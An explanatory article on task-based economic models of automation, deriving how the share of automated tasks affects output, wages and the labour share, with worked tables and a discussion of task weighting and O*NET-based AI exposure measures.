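# Task-based models of automation: what follows from treating work as a continuum of equal, divisible tasks

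## What is a task-based model of automation, and what does it assume about tasks?

A task-based model of automation is an economic model in which making a product means completing a set of tasks, and automation means that machines become able to do tasks that only workers could do before. In an example from Restrepo (2023), *Automation*, a firm making a car has to design it, procure parts, assemble them and weld them. A task is any unit of work that contributes to output and that labour can do, or that capital (machines, software, equipment) can do once the task is automated. Economists use these models to work out how automation affects output, wages and the labour share, which is the fraction of income that goes to wages. Restrepo considers industrial robots and payroll software, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the same kind of model to consider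 AI that can perform every task humans can.

### Production functions, wages and substitution

A production function gives the quantity of output produced from given quantities of inputs. In a bakery with three ovens, for example, one baker might make 100 loaves a day, two 180, three 240 and four 280. The fourth baker's marginal product is the extra 40 loaves. If a loaf brings in £3 after flour and fuel, those loaves are worth £120 a day, and the owner would not hire a fourth baker at a higher wage. At a lower wage, owners would compete for bakers and bid the wage up, so in a competitive market the wage settles at the value of the marginal product. The four bakers are interchangeable, so each earns £120, although they average 70 loaves each, worth £210. A change in technology can raise that average while lowering what one more worker adds, in which case output rises and wages fall.

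Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, as when a fourth oven raises what a fourth baker adds. They are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as when a dough mixer replaces kneading by hand. Task models use both relations. Within a narrow task, machine and worker are usually perfect substitutes. Restrepo's example is a robot that can fully replace a person at welding car parts. Different tasks are usually much harder to substitute for one another, since extra welding does little to make up for a missing engine.

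Economists measure that give with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function is the form in which σ stays the same whatever the quantities. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12\,x_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12\,x_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

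At σ = 1 the formula has to be read as a limit, and it becomes the square root of $x_1x_2$, a case of what economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Here is output when the second task stays at 1 and the first one grows:

| σ | $x_1=1$ | $x_1=2$ | $x_1=100$ | $x_1$ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.98 | approaches 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

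Doubling the first task raises output by about the same amount in every row, so σ matters little for modest changes, but it matters a great deal for a hundredfold increase. When σ is below one, the tasks are complements, and the scarce task becomes a bottleneck that caps output however much the other increases. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "weak link" production function. Like them, Korinek and Suh work with σ below one.

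### Why measure shares of tasks?

Real production involves far more than two tasks. Most task models assume a continuum, with one task for every point on a line of length one. Counting tasks can't distinguish a small part of the line from a large one, because both contain infinitely many points. There are as many points between 0 and 0.3 as between 0.3 and 1, even though the first stretch is 0.3 long and the second is 0.7. Modellers therefore measure length, which gives the share of tasks that machines can do rather than the number.

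Korinek and Suh order tasks by complexity, by which they mean the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them, and write Φ for the share of tasks simple enough to automate. Their production function is the two-task formula with an integral, a sum over infinitely many slivers, in place of the two halves:

$$Y=A\left(\int y(i)^{\rho}\,d\Phi(i)\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ stands for the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ in the two-task formula, $A$ is overall productivity and $y(i)$ is the amount of task $i$. For an automated task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so $y(i)=k(i)+\ell(i)$, where $k(i)$ is capital and $\ell(i)$ is labour. For any other task, $y(i)=\ell(i)$. The next section derives the wage from this formula.

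### The older view: technology makes a factor more productive

Before task models, most economists wrote output as $Y=F(A_KK,\,A_LL)$, with $K$ for capital and $L$ for labour. They modelled progress as a rise in $A_K$, which has the same effect on output as adding machines, or in $A_L$, which has the same effect as adding workers. David Autor, introducing the task approach, calls this kind of function "anthropomorphic" because it gives labour one role and machinery another.

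Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, worked out what the older view implies for wages. If automation is treated as better capital, each one per cent improvement in machines raises wages by $s_K/\varepsilon$ per cent, where $s_K$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose these are 0.35 and 0.7, both within the ranges they consider realistic. Machines that are 10 per cent better then raise wages by about 5 per cent, and they also raise the labour share. If automation is treated as better labour, the formula becomes $1-s_K/\varepsilon$, which with these numbers again gives a wage gain of about 5 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo find these wage gains hard to reconcile with their own evidence that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American localities that adopted them.

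In a task model, automation moves the boundary between the tasks done by labour and those done by capital. In Restrepo's account, the older models fix the weights on capital and labour in the production function, while automation shifts them towards capital. If the amounts of capital and labour are held fixed, the labour share then falls whatever the value of σ. The wage can rise or fall, because cheaper production raises output and therefore demand for labour (the productivity effect), while machines take over work that people used to do (the displacement effect). *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) keeps the two older kinds of progress and analyses automation and the creation of new tasks alongside them.

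The two views are closer algebraically than this contrast suggests. Aghion and colleagues show that, when σ is below one, automation is equivalent to making labour more productive and capital less productive. With σ at 0.5, raising the automated share from 50 to 60 per cent has the same effect as making workers 56 per cent more effective and machines 31 per cent less effective, because the same stock of capital is spread over more tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo deny that automation amounts to any combination of factor-augmenting improvements, which is consistent with this result because the change in capital's productivity is a loss. Still, someone starting from the older view would be unlikely to describe a new machine as making capital less productive.

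### Where the continuum came from

The continuum device comes from trade theory. Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977), in *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model*, asked which goods each of two countries would make. They ordered the goods from 0 to 1, starting with those in which the home country had the greatest advantage relative to the foreign one. The home country makes every good up to a borderline good, and the foreign country makes the rest. "Perhaps surprisingly", they wrote, the continuum "simplifies the analysis neatly". With a short list of goods, a small change in wages may shift no production between countries, or it may shift a whole industry. The border may also stay at a good that both countries make, so the analyst has to work through separate cases. On a continuum, the border moves smoothly. It lies where a falling curve crosses a rising one,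 and calculus gives the effect of any small change.

Their model also shows why shares are useful to know. The home country's share of world income equals the share of spending that goes to the goods it produces. If we substitute machines for the foreign country and tasks for goods, we get very nearly a model of automation, in which labour's share of income equals the share of spending on tasks that people still do.

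Joseph Zeira added machines to this kind of model in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). His machines take over the making of intermediate goods, which later authors relabelled as tasks. Aghion and colleagues give a simplified version with a finite list of tasks, in which output is $AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$ and α reflects the share and importance of the automated tasks. Automation thus changes an exponent that older models treated as fixed. Zeira also made adoption a choice. *Machines as Engines of Growth* explains that producers buy the machine only when wages are high enough to make it profitable, and the 1998 paper found that adoption therefore widens productivity gaps between countries. The model implies that growth and capital's share of income should keep rising as automation proceeds, but Aghion and colleagues point out that both were fairly stable in the United States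 for most of the twentieth century.

Zeira's model did not explain which tasks machines can do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) addressed this in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by looking at work from a "machine's-eye" view. They argued that computers could replace people at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and made people more valuable at the rest. They then compared this account with US government ratings of occupations. Between 1970 and 1998, labour's input of routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points on a percentile scale set in 1960, while its input of nonroutine interactive tasks rose by 11.5. Their formal model had only two tasks and no continuum. Machines now do some of the tasks they gave as examples of nonroutine work, including driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque, and a model with a fixed division between two kinds of task cannot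 easily represent that change.

According to *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024), Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model took the continuum of tasks from Dornbusch and colleagues and divided it among workers of low, middle and high skill, with machines able to take over some of the tasks. The model could therefore show automation harming workers in one part of the pay scale but not another.

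Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 growth model added a second moving border. Their line of tasks runs from $N-1$ to $N$, so its length is always one. Automation raises the point below which machines can do the work. New tasks, in which people have the advantage, raise $N$, adding to the top of the line while old tasks drop off the bottom. If both borders advance together, the labour share can stay constant, which solves the problem in Zeira's model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the gain to labour from new tasks the reinstatement effect. Korinek and Suh leave this effect out. They argue that if tasks are divided finely enough, innovation only recombines old ones, so the set of tasks in their model never changes.

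### Five assumptions about tasks

The simplest models that treat work as "a continuum of tasks" make five assumptions, and it is possible to accept some and reject others. A bookkeeper at a plumbing firm can illustrate them. She enters suppliers' invoices, matches them to the bank statement, chases late payers, runs the payroll, files the tax return and warns the owner when cash is short.

If tasks are *infinitely small*, a single task has no length on the line, and automating it alone does not change output. "Runs the payroll" is much too big to be such a task. It has to be divided into looking up hours, applying a tax code and checking a total, and then into still smaller pieces. Korinek and Suh deliberately work at this level. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists teaching the theories of economics as one task of an economist. They divide it into recalling the theories,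 preparing slides, decoding students' questions and grading problem sets, among other things. Even these pieces have some size, so the continuum is an approximation to a very long list. Autor and colleagues study automation without a continuum, using a model with two tasks.

*Equal weight* means that every task enters the production function in the same way, so the share of tasks automated is also the share of importance automated. If software takes over 60 per cent of the bookkeeper's tasks, it has taken over 60 per cent of what matters in her job. The owner might object that a late tax return brings a penalty while a misfiled receipt costs nothing. A continuum doesn't require equal weight. Dornbusch and colleagues let people spend more on some goods than on others, and Restrepo lets the productivity of workers and machines differ from task to task, so the relevant share is weighted. Korinek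 and Suh, like Aghion and colleagues, set all those productivities to one, which lets a single number, the automated share, describe the whole state of technology.

Models in this literature differ on the size and weight of tasks, but most assume *divisible time*, meaning that workers and machines can split their time among tasks in any proportion without loss. Autor and colleagues state explicitly that a worker can supply routine work, nonroutine work or any mixture, so a day split evenly between the two yields half of what a full day of each would produce. In their equilibrium, nobody mixes because each worker does best to specialise. The assumption matters more in a continuum. When software takes over the invoices, the bookkeeper's freed hours have to spread evenly over all her remaining tasks, including those that may need only a few minutes a month. The formula leaves out the time she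 loses picking up a half-finished tax return or waiting for a late payer to ring back.

*Separability* means that how well one task is done, or who does it, has no effect on how productive anyone is at another. In the formula above, $y(i)$ depends only on the capital and labour in task $i$. Separable tasks can still be strong complements, because matching the bank statement is worth little until somebody has entered the invoices. But separability rules out the possibility that entering the invoices herself makes the bookkeeper faster at matching and better at noticing a supplier who billed twice. If it does, handing the invoices to software makes her worse at a task she keeps. The assumption also affects what a model can find. Autor and colleagues contrast their model with one by Borghans and ter Weel, in which the tasks of computers and workers are inseparable. In that model, computers change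 wages but do not directly cause the movement of labour between kinds of task that Autor and colleagues set out to explain.

The last assumption, *constant returns to scale*, is also the oldest, and pre-task models made it too. It means that doubling all inputs doubles output, so two bookkeepers with two computers keep twice as many books as one bookkeeper with one. This guarantees that wages and the return to capital add up to exactly the value of output, so any share labour loses goes to capital. It is also why better machines always raise wages in the older view, since with two inputs and constant returns, more of one never reduces the marginal value of the other. Finally, it makes output per person independent of the size of a firm or team, so one bookkeeper serving only the plumbers is as productive as each of fifty in an office serving the whole town. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's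 theory of teams, by contrast, output per person depends on how many people divide the work.

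## How does the model turn a share of automated tasks into a wage?

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. In a task model, that amount depends on how firms allocate machines and workers across tasks, because an extra worker adds more where labour is scarce. The static model of Korinek and Suh is a useful example because it makes all five assumptions and gives a short formula for the wage.

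### Spreading machines and people over the tasks

The economy has $L$ units of labour, $K$ units of capital and a share Φ of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh choose units so that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. If $K=10$ and $L=1$, there is enough machinery to do the work of ten people for every person, but only on tasks that machines can do at all. Output is again

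$$Y=A\left[\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,d\Phi(i)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

with σ below one. Four of the five assumptions are already in this line. The integral treats tasks as infinitely small. No task has a coefficient of its own, which is equal weight. The amount $y(i)$ depends only on the capital and labour in task $i$, which is separability. And the outer exponent undoes the inner one, so doubling every $y(i)$ doubles $Y$, which is constant returns to scale.

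Within an automated task, output is the sum of capital and labour: $y(i)=k(i)+\ell(i)$. Acemoglu and colleagues, who make the same assumption, call it a simplification because some work done mainly by people needs tools such as hammers. They argue that this matters little as long as the tools account for a small part of the task's cost.

Suppose for now that a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. Firms will then use machines for every task a machine can do, so all the capital goes to the automated tasks and all the labour to the rest.

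How much does each task get? If one automated task had more capital than another, a firm could raise output by moving some across, because the last unit in the well-supplied task adds less than the same unit would add in the other. The firm gains from such moves until every automated task has the same amount. Equal weight is what makes "the same amount" the right place to stop. If some tasks mattered more than others, the important ones would end up with more. The same reasoning applies to labour, and here divisible time comes in, because workers must be able to cut their hours into whatever slices an even spread requires. The result is

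$$k=\frac{K}{\Phi}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell=\frac{L}{1-\Phi}$$

in each automated task and each remaining task respectively. Strictly, these are amounts per unit of length on the line of tasks, since an infinitely small task can't hold a whole worker. It may help to picture a hundred equal tasks and a worker with a hundred hours. She starts by giving each task one hour. When machines take over fifty of the tasks, she gives two hours to each of the others, and when they have taken ninety, she gives ten hours to each of the last ten.

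Since all automated tasks now look alike, and so do all the others, the integral shrinks to two terms:

$$Y=A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{K}{\Phi}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\Phi)\left(\frac{L}{1-\Phi}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Collecting the powers of Φ gives the form that Korinek and Suh print:

$$Y=A\left[\Phi^{\frac1\sigma}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\Phi)^{\frac1\sigma}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

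This is an ordinary CES function of capital and labour, except that the weights on the two inputs depend on Φ. The function depends on which tasks machines can do only through their share of all tasks.

### From output to the wage

The wage is the derivative of this function with respect to $L$. It is easiest to read in this form:

$$w=A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{Y}{\ell}\right)^{\frac1\sigma},\qquad \ell=\frac{L}{1-\Phi}$$

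The fraction is total output divided by the amount that people get done in each of their tasks. When this ratio is large, human tasks are scarce and the wage is high. The exponent $1/\sigma$ determines how strongly scarcity affects pay. At σ = 0.5, doubling the ratio multiplies the wage by four. The return on a unit of capital, $R$, has the same form, with $k=K/\Phi$ in place of $\ell$.

Separability matters in this step because an extra hour adds only to the task the worker spends it on. Constant returns matter too because they ensure that $wL+RK=Y$.

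When σ = 1, labour's share of income equals its share of the tasks, $1-\Phi$. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that at other values of σ, labour's share of income also depends on the wage and the cost of capital. If σ is below one and machines are abundant, people can do half the tasks and still earn nearly all the income.

### An example with ten units of capital

Let $A=1$, $L=1$, $K=10$ and σ = 0.5. The inner exponent is then −1, and the formulas simplify to

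$$Y=\frac{1}{\Phi^2/10+(1-\Phi)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w=\left[Y(1-\Phi)\right]^2$$

When machines can do half the tasks, the denominator is 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275, so output is 3.64. Half of that is 1.82, and its square is 3.31, which is the wage. Doing the same for other values of Φ gives this table:

| Automated share Φ | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labour share |
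|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 3.64 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.19 | 4.66 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 5 | 9.62 | 3.70 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 10 | 10.99 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 10/11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

Output and the return to capital both rise from each row of the table to the next. The wage more than quadruples, peaking at about 4.66 when Φ is close to 0.70, and then falls. In the last row, output is eleven times what it was with no automation, but the wage is exactly the same as it was then.

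The value of σ in this example is common, but there is little evidence for it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also use 0.5, which they take from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo and trace to an estimate by Anders Humlum across three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below one to above one. Substitution between broad groups of occupations may also be much easier or harder than substitution between tasks as narrow as those Korinek and Suh define, such as reading an invoice and checking a total.

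### Why the wage rises and then falls

The wage formula contains Φ in two places: in output, and in the amount of labour per remaining task. Taking percentage changes separates them:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{d\Phi}=\frac1\sigma\left[\frac{d\ln Y}{d\Phi}-\frac{1}{1-\Phi}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the productivity effect. Output grows when plentiful capital takes over a task from scarce labour, and producing more requires more of the tasks that only people can do. The second term is the displacement effect. Workers who used to do the newly automated task move into the remaining tasks, where an extra worker then adds less to output. The wage therefore rises when output grows by a larger percentage than the set of human tasks shrinks.

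In the example, raising Φ from 0.50 to 0.51 increases output by 3.3 per cent and removes 2 per cent of the human tasks, and the wage rises by 2.6 per cent. Raising Φ from 0.80 to 0.81 increases output by only 2.3 per cent and removes 5 per cent of the human tasks, because fewer remain, so the wage falls by 5.6 per cent.

Both effects become worse for the worker as Φ rises. Each further point of automation takes a bigger fraction of the remaining human tasks. It also saves less, because the same ten units of capital must cover more tasks and so become more expensive. At Φ = 0.5, a worker costs a hundred times as much as the capital that could replace her. At 0.8 she costs about six times as much, and at 0.9 only 23 per cent more. Firms still automate at that point because it saves them some money, but doing so adds hardly any output to raise the demand for labour elsewhere.

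Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly argue that real automation technologies are most likely to reduce the demand for labour when the workers they replace had low wages and the machine is only slightly better. They call such technologies "so-so". If two machines take over the same tasks, the less productive one is worse for wages because it adds less output. In this model, mediocre machines are therefore usually a greater concern than impressive ones, although critics of automation often worry most about the latter.

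Korinek and Suh prove that, with capital fixed, the wage always has this hump shape. The productivity effect is larger at Φ = 0, but the displacement term grows without limit as Φ approaches 1, so the wage must turn down somewhere in between. For σ = 0.5, the wage peaks when the share of tasks left to people is $1/\sqrt{1+K/L}$. That share is 0.30 with ten units of capital per worker and 0.71 with one unit, so in the second case the wage starts to fall when machines can do only 29 per cent of tasks. Workers can therefore gain from much more automation when there is more capital per worker.

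### The point at which labour stops being scarce

The derivation began by supposing that labour earns more than capital. This holds as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour, that is, as long as $K/\Phi>L/(1-\Phi)$. The two sides are equal at

$$\Phi=\frac{K}{K+L}$$

which is 10/11, or about 0.91, in the example. In the table, capital per automated task falls from 20 and labour per remaining task rises from 1 until they meet at 11.

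Past this threshold, so few tasks still need a person that some workers are more useful doing tasks that machines can also do. A unit of labour is then worth one unit of capital, so output becomes $Y=A(K+L)$, and the wage and the return to capital both equal $A$. Further automation changes neither output nor wages, because there is no longer any advantage in giving another task to machines.

The threshold does not depend on the elasticity σ, so strong complementarity does not protect workers from reaching it. Even indispensable work pays well only if the people able to do it are scarce, and in this model every worker can do every remaining task. Workers therefore compete for those tasks until the premium is gone. A low σ does, however, change the path to the threshold.

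Korinek and Suh show this with a second case, in which $K$ is again 10 and σ is 0.2. The wage bill (total wages, which equal the wage when $L=1$) climbs steadily until the share of tasks machines can do, Φ, reaches about 0.83, then falls by about 85 per cent. Putting their numbers into the wage formula gives a wage of about 6.8 at the peak, 1.6 at Φ = 0.9, and 1 at the threshold. With σ at 0.5, the fall from the peak was nearly as large, at 79 per cent, but it was spread over 21 percentage points of automation, compared with about 9 when σ is 0.2.

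In the σ = 0.2 economy, wages rise with automation over four-fifths of the range and then drop. Someone who fitted a curve to the rising wages would be most confident in it just before the drop. Korinek and Suh describe the side of the threshold where labour is scarce as the world of the past 200 years. The model predicts wage growth before the peak, so two centuries of growth are consistent with it but don't indicate how far away the peak is.

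### How new tasks raise the demand for labour

Nothing in this derivation pushes Φ back down. In the framework of Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks do. They write the wage bill as output times the labour share, and the labour share as

$$s_L=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{R/A_K}{W/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

where Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. $W/A_L$ and $R/A_K$ are the wage and the cost of capital, each divided by the productivity of that input. At given prices, automation lowers Γ and the labour share with it. New tasks raise both, which is the reinstatement effect. New tasks also make production more efficient, so output grows as well. Both parts of the wage bill go up, and the demand for labour rises without the tug-of-war that automation brings.

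Acemoglu and colleagues give radiology as one example, which became a major occupation because of advances in radiography. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

In the worked example, suppose that machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, and that a tenth of tasks, all of them automated, become obsolete and are replaced by new tasks that only people can do. Φ falls to 0.7 and the wage recovers from 3.70 to 4.66, but output falls from 9.62 to 7.19, so no firm would choose to make the change. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem by assuming that people are more productive at newer tasks than at older ones. Korinek and Suh set every productivity to one, and on that assumption new human tasks would reduce output. The claim that new tasks always raise the demand for labour therefore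 depends on people being productive enough at them for firms to adopt them.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* falls between these two. It includes new tasks, but they cost as much to perform as existing human tasks, so they add nothing to efficiency. Korinek and colleagues assume one new task for every two that AI automates in their mildest scenario, one for every four in the middle one, and none in the most extreme. In their model, moving tasks between people and machines affects the average wage only by changing the price of capital. If capital were available in any quantity at a fixed price, these new tasks would not change the average wage. They therefore protect wages only to the extent that capital is scarce, whereas new tasks that made people more productive would raise wages in any case.

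Both displacement and new tasks appear to affect pay. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and gender, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. A group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation saw its wage fall by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and hours worked per person fall by 8.2 per cent. A group that gained 10 per cent more tasks saw its relative wage rise by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. The productivity effect raises everyone's pay, so it cancels out when groups are compared. The estimates therefore support the idea that losing tasks hurts the people who lose them, but they can't show whether the average worker is on the rising or the falling side of the hump.

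Korinek and Suh leave new tasks out because they think innovation only recombines old ones. Their example is writing prompts for AI systems, which combines deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. They may be right that the list of tasks stays the same, but their model also requires the proportions to stay the same. If new products call for more judging and less typing, and machines can do only the typing, the share of work that machines can do falls even without any new tasks.

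### What the calculation holds fixed

The rows of the table describe separate economies, not successive years in one economy. They differ only in the automated share, and each has ten units of capital. The wage falls past the peak because machines can do more tasks but the number of machines stays the same, so capital becomes scarce and labour plentiful.

If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the initial return of 0.25, raising Φ from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the capital stock from 10 to about 24 and the wage from 4.66 to about 8.9. With fixed capital, the same increase in Φ lowers the wage to 3.70.

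The treatment of capital also explains an apparent contradiction in this literature. Acemoglu and colleagues derive almost the same wage equation as Korinek and Suh, with a productivity effect minus a displacement effect, but conclude that automation always raises the average wage. They attribute this to three features of their model: capital is available in any quantity at a constant cost, all markets are competitive, and returns to scale are constant. Korinek and Suh's static model has the last two features but not the first. Particular groups can still lose in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because automation may take many tasks from one group while the gains go to everyone. Korinek and Suh's model has only one kind of worker, so workers lose only if the average wage falls.

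Real economies are presumably somewhere in between. Korinek and colleagues measure the supply of capital by how many per cent the capital stock grows when the rental price of capital rises by one per cent, and they rerun two of their scenarios for 2030 with different values. AI performs 12 per cent of the economy's work in the "substantial" scenario and 30 per cent in the "extreme" one. The table gives the average wage in 2030, compared with what it would have been without AI:

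| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its price | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (their main case) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| no limit | +5.6% | +30.1% |

GDP is higher in all of these cases than it would have been without AI. Whether the average worker gains or loses depends on a number that, according to Korinek and Suh, nobody has measured. The fixed-capital case is more pessimistic than any row in this table. Korinek and Suh also treat it as pessimistic, because the fixed-capital wage becomes a lower bound when they let households save.

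The calculation also holds the quality of machines fixed. Because $K$ counts capital by what it can do, making machines twice as good at the tasks they already perform has the same effect as doubling their number. At Φ = 0.8, increasing $K$ from 10 to 20 units raises the wage from 3.70 to 7.72. Better AI can therefore lower the wage by taking on new tasks when Φ is past the peak, or raise it by improving at tasks it already does while labour is still the scarcer input. Actual systems tend to do both at once, which is a good reason not to predict wages from Φ alone. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their own model leaves out improvements in the tasks that capital already performed before 2024.

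Finally, the model has a fixed number of workers, all of them employed and able to do any human task. A single household owns both the labour and the capital, so its income is the whole of output. Output never falls as Φ rises, so the collapse in wages makes nobody poorer in the model. Outside the model, whether people became poorer would depend heavily on who owned the ten units of capital.

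## What counts as one task, and should every task count the same?

The wage calculation uses a single number, Φ, to represent everything that machines can do. To apply the formula to a real economy, one must first list its tasks and decide how much each one matters. Korinek and Suh give every task the same importance. In theory this assumption is hardly restrictive, but applied to a real list of tasks it can turn a predicted wage gain into a predicted loss.

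### Why unequal weights leave the formulas unchanged

Suppose the tax return matters four times as much to the plumbing firm as filing receipts does. The simplest fix is to count it as four tasks. On a continuum, a modeller can do this for every task at once. Give task $i$ a weight $\omega(i)$, scale the weights so that they add up to one, and write output as

$$Y=A\left[\int \omega(i)^{\frac1\sigma}\,y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

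The exponent on ω is a convention that keeps the next step tidy. Now let $x(i)=y(i)/\omega(i)$ be the amount of task $i$ per unit of weight. After substituting $\omega(i)x(i)$ for $y(i)$, the two powers of ω combine into ω itself:

$$Y=A\left[\int x(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,\omega(i)\,di\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

This is the original production function, except that each slice of the line counts by its weight instead of its length. Total labour and total capital also become weighted sums. So if Φ means the total *weight* of the tasks machines can do, the wage formula, the hump and the threshold at $K/(K+L)$ still hold. Korinek and Suh define Φ as a distribution over tasks of different complexity, which allows this reading.

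Reweighting can also account for differences in difficulty if they are the same for people and machines. With σ at 0.5, a task that takes both four times as long has twice the weight. But reweighting doesn't work for a task that machines do slowly and people do quickly. Firms then care how much better the machine is at each task, and one number no longer describes the technology.

Under this convention, workers spread their hours in proportion to the weights before any automation, so $\omega(i)$ can be measured as the share of working time that goes to task $i$. If everybody earns the same, it is also that task's share of pay. Once machines do part of the work, spending is a poor guide to the weights. In the economy with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.5, automated tasks with half the total weight account for only 9 per cent of spending, because plentiful capital makes them cheap.

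### Half the tasks, four different wages

Equal weight becomes a real assumption as soon as someone counts. Suppose a study finds that machines can do half the tasks on a list. In the same economy, the wage depends on how much weight that half carries:

| Weight of the automated half | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.55 | 1.54 | 99% |
| 50% (equal weight) | 3.64 | 3.31 | 91% |
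| 70% | 7.19 | 4.66 | 65% |
| 90% | 10.99 | 1.21 | 11% |

The wage is 1 with no automation, so workers gain in every row, but the gain ranges from 21 to 366 per cent. A little more automation would raise the wage in the 50 per cent row but lower it in the 90 per cent row, because the two rows are on opposite sides of the wage's peak.

The order of automation matters for the same reason. In an economy where half the tasks are light, with 20 per cent of the total weight, and the other half are heavy, the wage peaks when machines can do about 81 per cent of all tasks by count if the light ones are automated first, but about 44 per cent if the heavy ones are. Someone who tracked only the count would see wages start to fall at very different points and might look for the cause in policy or the business cycle.

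Task weights can also change while machines stay the same, for example when new products call for more judging and less typing. If such a shift lowered the automated share from 90 to 80 per cent, the wage in this economy would roughly triple, from 1.21 to 3.70.

Task lists compiled by asking people about their jobs leave out most of what machines took over long ago, so "half of today's tasks" does not correspond to a single value of Φ. Suppose machines become able to do half of the work that people *still* do. If Φ was 0.5 beforehand, it rises to 0.75 and the wage rises from 3.31 to 4.43. If Φ was 0.7, it rises to 0.85 and the wage falls from 4.66 to 2.51. Whether the wage rises or falls therefore depends on how much work was already automated.

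### Where lists of tasks come from

Most American research takes its tasks from O*NET. According to *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the database sorts about 55,000 job titles into some 900 occupations and describes their work in roughly 18,000 task statements. Surveys ask workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it. O*NET also has a coarser scheme of work activities, with four levels of 2,040, 332, 37 and 9 entries. The size of "one task" therefore depends on choices the database's compilers made for job-seekers and careers advisers, who don't need tasks to be equally important.

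Exposure scores build on these lists. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues assessed whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes without loss of quality. They separated tasks where a chatbot alone would be enough from tasks that would need software built around the model. To score an occupation, they either weighted all its tasks equally or gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticizes most such indices for treating occupations as uniform bundles of tasks.

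Even with perfect weights, an exposure score is not an estimate of Φ, because it counts tasks that an LLM helps a person do in half the time, whereas Φ covers only tasks that machines can do without a person. The scores also go out of date quickly. The original ones are based on human and GPT-4 ratings of what LLMs could do in 2023, and Yin and colleagues later found that the same method gives notably different scores with newer models.

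Bouquet and Sheffi tried to replace the count of tasks with shares of work. They converted each answer about frequency into a number of occurrences a year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 260 for daily ones and 2,080 for those done hourly or more, and divided it by the total for the occupation. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so with equal weights any three would make up 16 per cent of the job. By their measure, the three largest make up 31 per cent on average across occupations. In the economy as a whole, a tenth of the tasks account for 61 per cent of the labour.

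Measured exposure to AI depends on how tasks are weighted. Tasks that LLM-based software could speed up account for 42 per cent of labour but 51 per cent of pay. If pay reflects what an hour of work adds, the pay share is the better measure of how important those tasks are. But Bouquet and Sheffi had to value every hour in a job at the same wage, so an hour of a surgeon's paperwork counts as much as an hour of surgery.

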